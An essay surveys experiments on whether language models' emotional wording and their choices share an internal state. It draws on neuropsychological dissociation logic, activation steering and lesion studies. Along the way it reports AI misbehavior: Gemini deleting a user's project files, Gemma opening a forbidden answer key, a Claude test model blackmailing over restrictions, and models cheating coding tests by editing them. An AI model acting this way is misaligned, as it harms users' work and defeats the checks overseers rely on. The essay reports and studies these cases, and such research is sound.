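# Experiments that separate expressed emotion from behavior in language models

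## Two accounts of emotional text and the four things that can be measured

Large language models produce a fair amount of emotional text, which can sound apologetic, gushing, grumpy or, occasionally, despairing. Researchers disagree about whether the emotional wording is related to what the model does next.

In June 2025, Google's Gemini got stuck on a coding task and wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. The message ended with "I am deleting the entire project and recommending you find a more competent assistant", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing*. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. Similar wording often comes with no change in behavior. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders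 (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma, a smaller Google model. Gemma wrote "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", but its behavior mostly did not otherwise change.

That August, another Gemini session repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times by PC Gamer's count, and Google blamed an "infinite looping bug". Such a bug would explain the repetition but not the deleted files.

### What the two accounts predict

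On the mimicry account, emotional text reproduces human writing style and reflects no state that guides other behavior. Developers train models on human writing, including writing by people who call themselves idiots after repeatedly failing to fix a bug, so a model produces similar text after its own failed attempts. On this account, if the model also deletes files, the deletion has a different cause from the emotional text.

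According to the internal-state account, one internal state shapes both a model's emotional text and its other behavior. The best-known argument for this account comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) argue that representing a customer's anger or a character's desperation helps a model predict what that person will write next, because emotions change what people do as well as how they sound. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and in situations their guidance doesn't cover, it may rely on what it learned about people. In a companion article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

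Neither account requires that a model feel anything. The neutral term "affect-like state" means an internal condition that influences behavior somewhat as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels it.

Sceptics argue that a model can represent emotion concepts without having emotions. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that human text already contains a rich geometry of emotion concepts, so a model that compresses this text may inherit the relations among fear, anger and joy without acquiring an emotional life. Zare adds that changing the output by manipulating those concepts isn't enough to refute this, since the model uses concepts to predict text anyway. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, likewise think Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, which alter the output as any other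 feature of the context would. They don't see the narrowed attention or shifted motivation of a frightened person in these models.

Both objections are compatible with the internal-state account, though. If an inherited concept of desperation changes which action a model takes, then something inside the model guides both its words and its choices. This is what the internal-state account means, whether or not that thing should be called an emotion.

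Role-play could fit either account, depending on whether the role shapes the model's choices or only its words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes chatbots as "role-play all the way down", which sounds like mimicry, though a model playing a desperate character can also make desperate choices. The same paper grants that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the role-playing model can send email. Soligo and colleagues list internal states, deliberate role-play and learned statistical patterns as possible explanations of Gemma's outbursts, and acknowledge that their behavioral evidence can't decide among them.

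So experimenters change one of the four things and measure the others. For example, they might train or instruct a model to write calmly after repeated failures. Under the mimicry account, this changes only the model's style, so its choices should stay the same. Under the internal-state account, its choices should move back towards those of a model that never failed if the training or instruction removes the state, but should stay distorted if it only hides the state. Unchanged choices therefore fit both accounts, so a comparison with a model that never met the failures is essential.

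The two accounts are easier to tell apart when an experiment induces a state without emotional words, either by altering the model's internals or by describing a situation in flat language. If one state drives both the text and the choices, the choices should shift in a direction that suits the emotion even when the text stays bland. If emotional text is only style, the choices should shift no more than they would under any equally large disturbance.

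A change in tone alone is hard to interpret. The mimicry account predicts that the model's words will change but its choices will not. An instruction to sound gloomy could put the model in a gloomy state or only restyle its output, and the internal-state account predicts changed choices only in the first case. Unchanged choices therefore count against the internal-state account only if someone also checked that the internal state had changed. Neuropsychologists have formal rules for such patterns, which they call dissociations.

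### Four measures

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating four measurements as one. *Expressed emotion* is the emotional wording or tone of a model's text, as judged by a reader, a classifier or a word count. *Self-report* is a model's answer when asked about its own state. The two can differ for mundane reasons. For example, developers often train models to say that an AI has no feelings, and a model can say this right after a paragraph of anguished apology.

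An *internal emotion representation* is a pattern in the numbers inside the model that tracks an emotion concept and that researchers can read or alter. A *downstream choice* is a decision, action or task result that researchers measure separately from the emotional wording, such as whether the model deletes a file.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, took all four measurements from one model, Gemma 3 27B. They rejected its answers several times and had another model score the frustration in its final reply from 0 to 10. For self-report, they gave Gemma PANAS, a mood questionnaire that psychologists use with people, in a side branch of the conversation. They also measured frustration and desperation from the model's internals. In a separate set of 72 scenarios, they gave it chances to misbehave, such as by opening a forbidden answer key.

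When the model's answers to ordinary requests were rejected four times, the judge's frustration score rose to 4.58, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection. Every indicator moved towards distress, but the indicators did not always change together. On impossible puzzles, the judge found a lot of frustration, but the internal measure of frustration did not change significantly. After a neutral closing turn, the frustrated tone almost disappeared, but self-reported negative mood remained elevated.

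Gemma also misbehaved more often after seven rejections (65% of cases) than after seven neutral replies (49%), and nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Internal readings taken just before each opportunity to misbehave predicted misbehavior, but the judge's score for frustrated tone did not. This is a correlation in a single model, but anyone monitoring only the tone would have missed it.

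### Reading and altering a model's internals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model processes text through a series of layers; Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, has 42. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. The intermediate numbers computed during a run are called activations. They change with the text, while the model's weights, which are set in training, stay fixed.

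To find a pattern for an emotion, researchers usually compare averages. Let $h(x)$ stand for the residual stream at some chosen layer when the model processes text $x$, either averaged over the tokens or taken at the last one. Let $A$ be a set of texts about, say, desperation, and $B$ a set of comparison texts. The difference-of-means direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

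Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, so what $v$ encodes depends heavily on the choice of $B$. If desperate stories are compared with encyclopedia entries, $v$ may mostly encode "this is a story". Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main axes along which emotionally neutral transcripts vary. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a pain direction whose comparison texts describe fear, sadness and bodily sensations that don't hurt, so it doesn't just detect unpleasantness.

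The assumption that an emotion corresponds to a straight line is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption for emotions and found some curvature, though a linear approximation works well.

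A probe is a classifier that reads a property, such as an emotion, from the activations. The simplest kind takes the product $h \cdot v$, which measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. A trained probe learns a weighting $w$ and offset $b$ from labelled examples and turns $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability. Choi and Weber trained such probes on pairs of emotions, and in Gemma-2-9B their average accuracy exceeded 90% at every layer. The directions also seem fairly general. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) compared directions from synthetic sentences with directions from human-written text in five languages. The average similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

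An accurate probe shows that information about an emotion is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it or whose emotion it is. A model should represent grief when it answers a grieving user, for example. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The directions also respond to more than vocabulary. The "terrified" reading is higher when a message mentions 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when an otherwise identical message mentions 1,000 mg.

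Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behavior. While the model runs, researchers replace $h$ with $h + c\,v$ at a chosen layer, where $c$ sets the strength. Ferrara expresses the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of $h$, and uses doses from 0.3 to 1.5. At the highest dose, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as a typical $h$.

Steering a model with any large vector may change its behavior, whatever the vector represents, so careful studies include a control that uses a random vector of equal size or equal disruptive effect. Ferrara rescaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's next-token predictions as much as the pain direction did. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehavior fell by 4.0 percentage points, but a random vector of the same length lowered it by 4.2, so the drop is not evidence of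 an effect specific to desperation. Because their steering was weak, the result is only slight evidence that desperation plays no causal role in Gemma.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, so the change applies in every conversation, whereas steering ends when researchers stop adding the vector.

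A low-rank adapter reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complicated the change can be. Soligo and colleagues used rank 64 to train Gemma towards calmer replies.

### How earlier text shapes later text

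Each new token depends on the text before it, including what the model has just written. Once Gemini had written the sentence about deleting the project, deleting it was a natural continuation, because characters in fiction who announce an action often take it soon after. This explanation doesn't require a mood that lasted from the sentence to the action. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a chatbot as playing, at any moment, a whole set of characters consistent with the conversation so far. On this account, each despairing line rules out some of the calmer characters.

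Continuing from distressed text can make a model much more likely to express frustration. Soligo and colleagues took extremely distressed replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased what remained and had several models continue it. One was a version of Gemma they had fine-tuned to stay calm. Only 0.3% of its replies in their ordinary tests scored as highly frustrated, compared with 38% of its continuations of the distressed text.

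The model's structure is another reason to be careful. In an ordinary run, the model computes its activations from the text up to each point, so a researcher could recompute anything that passes from one reply to the next from the transcript. Zare notes that a single run goes through the layers in only one direction, and that anything resembling a lasting mood has to arise from outputs being fed back in as input. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation that holds a speaker's emotion steady across all tokens, but they found no convincing one, only local representations. The model can still recover an emotion when it becomes relevant again, because attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier ones.

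In tests by Soligo and colleagues, Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. The rise could come from a mood building up, or from each unhappy reply making the next one more likely, so persistence alone doesn't prove a state outside the text.

One way around this is a text-only control, in which experimenters show an unsteered model the text that steering produced. Whatever effect remains must come from the words. Jhaveri and colleagues used a different method for fine-tuned models. They gave the original Gemma and five fine-tuned versions identical conversation histories, all written by the original, so any difference in what came next had to come from the weights. All five misbehaved less than the original, one of them by 16.3 percentage points. Most of the improvement also appeared after histories without rejection, so the training had mainly made the models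 better behaved in general. Only two versions clearly reduced the extra misbehavior that rejection causes, by 12.5 and 18.7 points, and those two had also become worse at correcting errors.

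## The logic of single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use brain damage to work out how the mind is organised. If an injury ruins one ability and spares another, the two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out a weakness in this reasoning, which Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This could be because the temporal lobes deal only with sight, or because they deal with both senses and sight is more easily disrupted. Teuber therefore wanted a second kind of patient, with damage elsewhere, who has trouble with touch but not with sight. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

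Two memory patients, HM and KF, form a classic pair. After surgeons removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes, he couldn't commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that memories reached long-term storage through short-term memory. HM's case fits this theory, because long-term memory would need everything that short-term memory needs and more, but KF's case doesn't. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that the pattern was "theoretically impossible". Theories with a second route into long-term memory could explain both patients.

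People can also show an emotion without feeling it. After a stroke, or with motor neurone disease, some people develop pathological laughing and crying. They sob or laugh uncontrollably, often over something trivial, without feeling correspondingly sad or amused. Tears are still fairly good evidence of sadness in people without the condition. Likewise, an intervention that separates a language model's tone from its choices doesn't show that the two are unrelated when nobody intervenes.

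### Why one dissociation is weak evidence

Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Running demands more of the knee than walking does, so this doesn't mean that only running uses it, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*.

The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose a model has a single internal state, desperation, and its strength $s$, between 0 and 1, is the only thing that affects how reckless the model's choices are and how desperate its wording is. The choices become more reckless once $s$ exceeds 0.3, and the wording becomes desperate once $s$ exceeds 0.6.

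| Strength of the state (invented) | Reckless choices | Desperate wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No change | No change |
| 0.45 | More | No change |
| 0.75 | More | More |

In this example, one mechanism drives both the choices and the text, but the text changes only at a higher strength. A researcher who tested only a strength of 0.45 would see reckless choices and calm text, and might conclude that separate mechanisms produce them. If the thresholds were swapped, the same researcher would see desperate text and ordinary choices, as the mimicry account predicts, even though one state would still drive both.

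Testing several strengths helps. If the missing effect appears at a higher strength, a single state remains plausible. If the text stays calm at every strength that leaves the model coherent, the threshold explanation becomes less plausible, although a threshold could always lie just above that range.

A measure can also fail to change because it is already near the end of its scale. Suppose a judge rates the frustration in a model's replies from 0 to 10, and ordinary replies average 0.3. An intervention that makes the model calmer can lower this average by at most 0.3 points. Psychologists call this a floor effect. A ceiling effect would occur if a model already opened a forbidden answer key in 98% of cases, since making it desperate could raise the rate by at most two percentage points.

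Then there is precision. Yes-or-no choices carry much less information per trial than a graded score for tone. Suppose that researchers run 100 trials in each of two conditions, and the model misbehaves in about half of them. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and the experiment would usually miss a real increase of 10 points. If the tone score has a standard deviation of 1, the same number of replies gives a margin of only about 0.28 points on the 10-point scale. So "tone changed significantly, choices did not" may only mean that the tone score was more precise. A confidence interval is more useful than the word "unchanged". A change in choices of 1 point, give or take 2, is informative, whereas 1 point give or take 14 is close to no information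 at all. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with patients who fall just below the normal range on one test and just above it on another. Crawford and colleagues, whose proposal Davies describes, require the patient's two scores to differ significantly from each other.

Chater notes that even a single dissociation can still be a powerful constraint if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it. For example, if a model becomes more reckless while its text stays calm, desperate wording can't have caused the recklessness, whatever the thresholds are.

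### What a second dissociation adds

A double dissociation can rule out the single state with two thresholds. Suppose that one state of strength $s$ determines both how desperate the tone is, $t$, and how often the model chooses recklessly, $c$, and that neither ever falls as $s$ rises. Now compare two interventions, A and B. If A produces the more desperate tone, A must have produced the stronger state, and so it must produce at least as many reckless choices:

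$$t_A > t_B \;\Rightarrow\; s_A > s_B \;\Rightarrow\; c_A \ge c_B.$$

If A produces fewer reckless choices than B, no single state of this kind can explain the results, wherever the thresholds are. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this for any two measures that rise with a common source.

Shallice noticed that many apparent double dissociations don't meet this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient scores 95% on a first task and 70% on a second, while another patient scores 20% and 40%. Each does better on a different task, but the second patient is worse at both and may just have more damage to the same system. That could produce these scores if performance on the first task holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on the second declines steadily. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) calls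 this a weak double dissociation. The scores can rule out a single damaged system only if each patient outscores the other on one task.

Showing a double dissociation in a language model requires comparing the two interventions with each other on each measure. It isn't enough that one intervention affects tone more than choices and the other affects choices more than tone. The same check applies to crossovers between two steering directions, such as Ferrara's between pain and fear.

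The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose that steering a model towards desperation makes its choices more reckless without changing its tone, while training it to be calm softens its tone without changing its choices. Each intervention changes only one measure, but the steered model scores higher than the trained one on both. A single state could therefore in principle explain both results, if steering raised it and training lowered it. This explanation requires the tone to be at its ceiling and the choices at their floor before either intervention, which researchers can check. The argument against a single state is much stronger when both interventions start from the same baseline and push in the same direction.

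Combining HM and KF also requires assuming that their memories were organised alike before their injuries. Researchers who work on language models can avoid this assumption by running both interventions on copies of one model, but not if they take a result about tone from Gemma and a result about choices from Claude. The tasks should also be comparable. If tone is measured in casual chats and choices are measured in difficult coding problems, the settings may explain the difference between the results.

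Neuropsychologists generally assume that damage removes parts of the mind without adding new ones. This assumption fits steering less well, because steering adds a vector to the model's activations, and a large enough vector may push them into a range they never reach in ordinary use. A dissociation under heavy steering could be real and still be weak evidence about the unsteered model.

### Double dissociations without separate parts

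Davies argues that even when a double dissociation passes all of these tests, the conclusion that the two abilities depend on separate components, or modules, is an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. One of Shallice's examples is a double dissociation that nobody attributes to separate modules. One patient is blind 15 degrees from the centre of their gaze but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another patient has the opposite problem.

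In *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a small neural network that pronounced written words by first working out their meanings. Two patients had shown opposite reading problems. CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Cutting connections near the network's letter input mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Cutting connections to its "clean-up" units, which help it settle on the right meaning, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

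Yet the network had no component for either type of word. Its concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Bullinaria accepts the result, but thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places "modules", and suggests avoiding the word to reduce confusion.

Malharin and colleagues made 100 copies of a simpler network, with only two sets of connections, and cut connections at random. When they cut connections between letters and meanings, most copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete words, but some showed the reverse. So the same kind of damage, in the same place, produced both halves of a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such cases as the two tails of a bell curve. If performance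 varies randomly among damaged networks, a large enough sample will include examples at both extremes.

Very small networks make this worse. Bullinaria found that the double dissociations seen in them tend to disappear in larger networks, where no single unit matters much. Large language models have many units, but a researcher can still try hundreds of combinations of direction, layer and strength in an afternoon and publish only the two that form a double dissociation.

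In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argued that the method assumes what it sets out to show. Researchers look for "pure" cases, but whether a patient counts as pure depends on which modules the researchers already believe in. When a case doesn't fit, they can look for a purer one or add another module, so the list of modules keeps growing and no patient counts as evidence against the idea of modules.

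Committing to a prediction in advance is a partial answer. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, studied a model that names pictures but has no stage for assembling speech sounds. They predicted that damaging the model would give it trouble with the same pictures as people with aphasia (a loss of language caused by brain damage), but only for errors that don't depend on speech sounds. Across 175 pictures, the correlations between the model's results and the patients' ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 for six categories of response. For the two sound-based categories, where they had expected no match, the correlations were about 0.1 and not significant.

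In emotion research, a good double dissociation shows only that more than one thing must vary inside the model to produce both results. It doesn't show that the model has one part for emotional style and another for decisions.

### Plotting the two measures against each other

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber developed, extends the same reasoning to any number of conditions. The researcher plots one point per condition, with tone on one axis and choices on the other. If a single state drives both measures, and neither falls as the state gets stronger, all the points lie on one curve that never goes down. The curve can otherwise have any shape, so the two measures needn't share a scale or a threshold.

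These invented results pass the test:

| Condition (invented) | Distressed tone, 0–10 | Reckless choices |
|---|---|---|
| No rejections | 0.5 | 20% |
| Two rejections | 0.5 | 35% |
| Four rejections | 2.0 | 45% |
| Eight rejections | 5.0 | 45% |

Neither column falls from one row to the next. The first two rejections change only the choices, and the last four change only the tone. One growing state explains all four rows, but someone who reported just those two changes could call them a double dissociation.

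These results fail:

| Condition (invented) | Distressed tone, 0–10 | Reckless choices |
|---|---|---|
| No rejections | 0.5 | 20% |
| Eight rejections | 5.0 | 45% |
| Instruction to sound distressed | 6.0 | 20% |
| Steering towards desperation | 1.0 | 50% |

The instruction produces a more distressed tone than steering does, but fewer reckless choices. If a single state increased both, it would have to be both stronger and weaker under the instruction than under steering, which is impossible. With real data, the researcher would also have to show that no rising curve fits the points within sampling error.

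This reasoning assumes we know whether each measure rises or falls as the underlying state gets stronger, and we may not. Desperation might make a model cheat more, or it might make the model give up and do nothing, in which case misbehavior would fall as the state got stronger. A single state could then produce a falling curve when one measure is plotted against the other, and so a crossover between two conditions. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern for such cases, called reversed association. It requires one pair of conditions in which both measures rise together and another pair in which one rises while the other falls. No curve that only rises or only falls can fit both pairs. The failing table contains this pattern, since eight rejections raise both measures relative to none, while steering and the instruction move them in opposite directions.

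*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues that reversed association amounts to an ordinary double dissociation, because the pair of conditions across which both measures rise adds nothing once the direction of both measures is known. This seems right, but in emotion experiments the direction often isn't known in advance, so the extra pair is useful.

If expressed emotion and behavior change together, they may share one underlying state, but they may also reflect two states that happen to grow together. For instance, a model might learn an unhappy style from repeated rejection and separately become worse at following rules. If one changes without the other, a single cause can't explain all of the results. The internal-state account could still be true, since an instruction about style may change the wording without changing the state.

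### Damaging language models on purpose

Several research groups have borrowed the neuropsychologists' method by disabling parts of language models and examining the language problems that follow. They didn't study emotion, but their results give some idea of how separable a model's abilities are.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce two classic language disorders in 11 models by switching off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and leave out small grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. The two disorders are a textbook double dissociation. For each disorder, a search switched off more and more heads until a classifier, trained largely on transcripts of patients,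 detected the disorder in the model's story. The search then restored every head it could without losing the effect.

If the two disorders had separate mechanisms, the two sets of heads should have overlapped about as much as random sets. Across 13 pairs of lesions, they shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance, and the overlap was significant in 11 pairs. Some of the overlap came from the search procedure, which added heads with tied scores in the same order each time. Without those heads, the overlap was 383, compared with 156 expected by chance, so most of the excess remained.

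The lesions were also less specific than they first appeared. On new prompts, they damaged the models' language in general but produced the intended disorder in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had found combinations of heads that gave the right label on one answer. Juola and Plunkett's bell curve illustrates much the same selection problem.

Steering worked better. For each disorder, the researchers computed the difference-of-means direction between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. They then used these directions to steer seven models on new prompts and asked two experts to label the answers.

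| Label given by at least one expert | Steered towards Broca's | Steered towards Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca-like | 44 of 76 | 13 of 77 |
| Wernicke-like | 9 of 76 | 44 of 77 |

This is the kind of crossover Shallice wanted, since each direction does better than the other on its own disorder. But the two directions were nearly parallel, with typical similarities between 0.79 and 0.90. They shared mostly a general tendency towards disordered speech, and the small remaining difference determined the type of disorder. Two emotion directions could likewise overlap heavily and have opposite effects on some choice. That would show that the difference between the directions matters, but not that the model has a separate component for each emotion.

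The same experiments show why random-direction controls are useful. Removing a lesion's own direction from the activations eliminated the disorder in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51. In nearly all of the 53 cases, the model produced garbled text rather than healthy speech.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) controls for the severity of damage more carefully than most studies. The researchers deleted weights from five models with about a billion parameters each and collected 112,426 outputs. Damage to attention led to relatively more problems with fluency and the form of words, while damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, led to more vague or off-topic text. This difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so overall severity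 alone doesn't explain it. The difference was small, with an overall distance of 3.7 percentage points between the two symptom profiles, and the symptoms were distributed quite differently from those of human patients. In a larger model with seven billion parameters, disabling a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so a null result can mean that the intervention was too weak.

Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, looked for a double dissociation and didn't find one. They trained a network, much smaller than a language model and with an older design, to repeat words, then disabled its 128 units one at a time. The damage caused more errors on made-up words than on real ones, and never clearly the reverse. Made-up words were also harder for the undamaged network, so a shared mechanism could explain this result.

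Overall, these studies suggest that abilities in neural networks are partly separable in their effects but depend on largely the same machinery. I expect the same is true of emotional tone and choices.

### A checklist for the emotion experiments

These questions apply to any experiment that seems to separate a model's expressed emotion from its downstream choices.

1. Did the researchers measure tone and choices separately, in the same model and on comparable tasks?
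2. Did they check that the internal state changed, or only that the words did?
3. Did the measure that stayed still have room to move, and how small a change could the experiment have detected?
4. Did they try several strengths, so that a higher threshold can't explain the missing effect?
5. Does a second intervention show the reverse pattern, from the same baseline and in the same direction?
6. Does a random direction with an equal disruptive effect do the same thing?
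7. Could the altered text alone have changed the choices?
8. Did they choose the comparison before seeing the results, and does it hold on new prompts?

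## Steering desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the dispute over what it showed

The best-known result in this area comes from a blackmail test in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test, the model faces restrictions on its capabilities and can threaten to reveal an extramarital affair. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the model that blackmailed was an early, unreleased version of Claude.

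Goldenberg and Gross report that steering towards "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the same figures but attributes the 72% to steering towards "desperate" alone and the 0% to raising "calm".

A rise of 50 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error would be about 12 points even with only 100 trials per condition. Neither paper mentions a control that steered in random directions for this test, but if steering merely disrupted the model, it probably wouldn't increase blackmail in one direction and eliminate it in the other.

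### How desperate the steered text looked

The blackmail result shows expressed emotion separating from behavior only if the model's wording stayed calm while its choices changed. Goldenberg and Gross don't describe the wording. Jeong says a model can appear composed while its "desperate" direction is highly active, but gives no tone scores from the blackmail test.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes the text Claude produced under steering in Anthropic's tests of reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on a task without doing the task. Steering towards desperation made Claude cheat more, but its text showed no signs of desperation. Steering away from calm also made it cheat more, but the text became agitated, with capitalised interjections, sentences that trailed off into ellipses and open statements that it was going to cheat.

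The reward hacking result is therefore a single dissociation. If the text really was calm, desperate wording can't have caused the cheating. But one internal state could still drive both, if it causes cheating at a lower level than it causes desperate wording. To rule that out, steering towards desperation would have to produce more cheating than steering away from calm, despite the calmer text. Peiris doesn't give the cheating rates for these two conditions.

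The blackmail result is harder to classify. If Goldenberg and Gross are right that the steering also suppressed calm, the blackmailing model may have sounded agitated, judging by the reward-hacking tests. Unless someone has scored the model's text, the jump from 22% to 72% can't be treated as a case of composed text hiding desperation. The jump is still evidence against the mimicry account, though this is provisional until someone runs a text-only control.

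### What open-weight models reproduced

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have tried the method on models that anyone can download. They have had the most success reproducing how the emotion directions are arranged. In Claude, the 171 directions differ mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and then in arousal (how worked up someone is).

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found nearly the same arrangement in Gemma-2-27B before any training as an assistant. The main axis accounted for 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) compared the main axis with human ratings of valence. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to Claude's 0.81. Results for arousal were less reliable,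 with correlations of up to 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories but no more than about 0.2 when Apertus did.

These similarities are weak evidence about behavior, because much of the arrangement may come from the meanings of individual words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this by averaging word vectors that don't change with context. Although the stories avoided naming the emotion, these averages identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. These averages can't explain the steering results, so replications of the steering matter more than the similarities.

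The *Gemotions* project repeated the blackmail test on Gemma-4-31B, with 100 trials per condition. It steered at layer 40 of 60 with a coefficient of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Away from calm | 91% |
| Towards desperate | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Towards calm | 82% |

The project's write-up, *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), treats the 9-point spread as proof of a causal effect and attributes its small size to the high baseline. But the margin of error on that difference is also about 9 points, and desperation alone raised blackmail by only 3 points. The high baseline also doesn't explain why calm reduced blackmail by only 4 points, since the rate could have fallen by 86. The order of the four conditions matches Anthropic's result, but the experiment is too small to count as a replication, and the steering may have been too weak.

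In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong repeated an Anthropic experiment on which activities a model prefers, using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and vectors half as long as a typical activation. Steering with "hostile" lowered the activities' average preference score by 303 points in Claude but raised it by 0.7 in Llama. Only 3 of 35 emotions moved Llama's preferences in the expected direction. Hong suggests that Llama's safety training is responsible, because positive emotions made the model avoid unsafe activities more strongly. However, all ten emotions tested in Hong's earlier, smaller run on Llama had the expected sign, so details of the method may matter just as much.

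Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, found that steering a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters towards pressure raised the probability that it chose a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%. In a version with 0.8 billion parameters, the probability fell from 15.8% to 11.8%. The experiment used only four prompts, so neither change means much.

Jeong steered nine small models and checked their text with a separate emotion classifier, which detected the intended change of tone in 37 of 40 cases. Jeong applied the steering at every layer, at strengths from 0.5% to 5% of the size of the residual stream. At the top of that range, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 produced incoherent text. Jeong didn't measure the models' choices separately from their text, so these experiments confirm only that steering changes expressed emotion.

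### The closest replication

The most convincing replication tested reward hacking rather than blackmail. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, usually by editing the tests. They built a "task badness" direction in addition to a desperation direction, by comparing stories about everyday jobs going badly with stories about jobs going well. None of the stories involved cheating, and the instructions for writing them ruled out emotional words.

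On one task the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. The researchers then subtracted various directions, each scaled to a quarter of the typical size of the residual stream.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Random | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

On a second task, the model cheated in 41% of unsteered runs, 83% of runs with desperation added, and 87% of runs with task badness added. So steering desperation can raise or lower cheating in a model that Anthropic didn't make. Steering with the random direction had no effect, but steering with nostalgia had some, so part of the reduction in cheating isn't specific to desperation.

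Adding task badness also made Qwen write more about frustration and failure, for example that there was "literally no other way to make it pass". Tone and choices changed together here, and the gloomy text may itself have encouraged the cheating.

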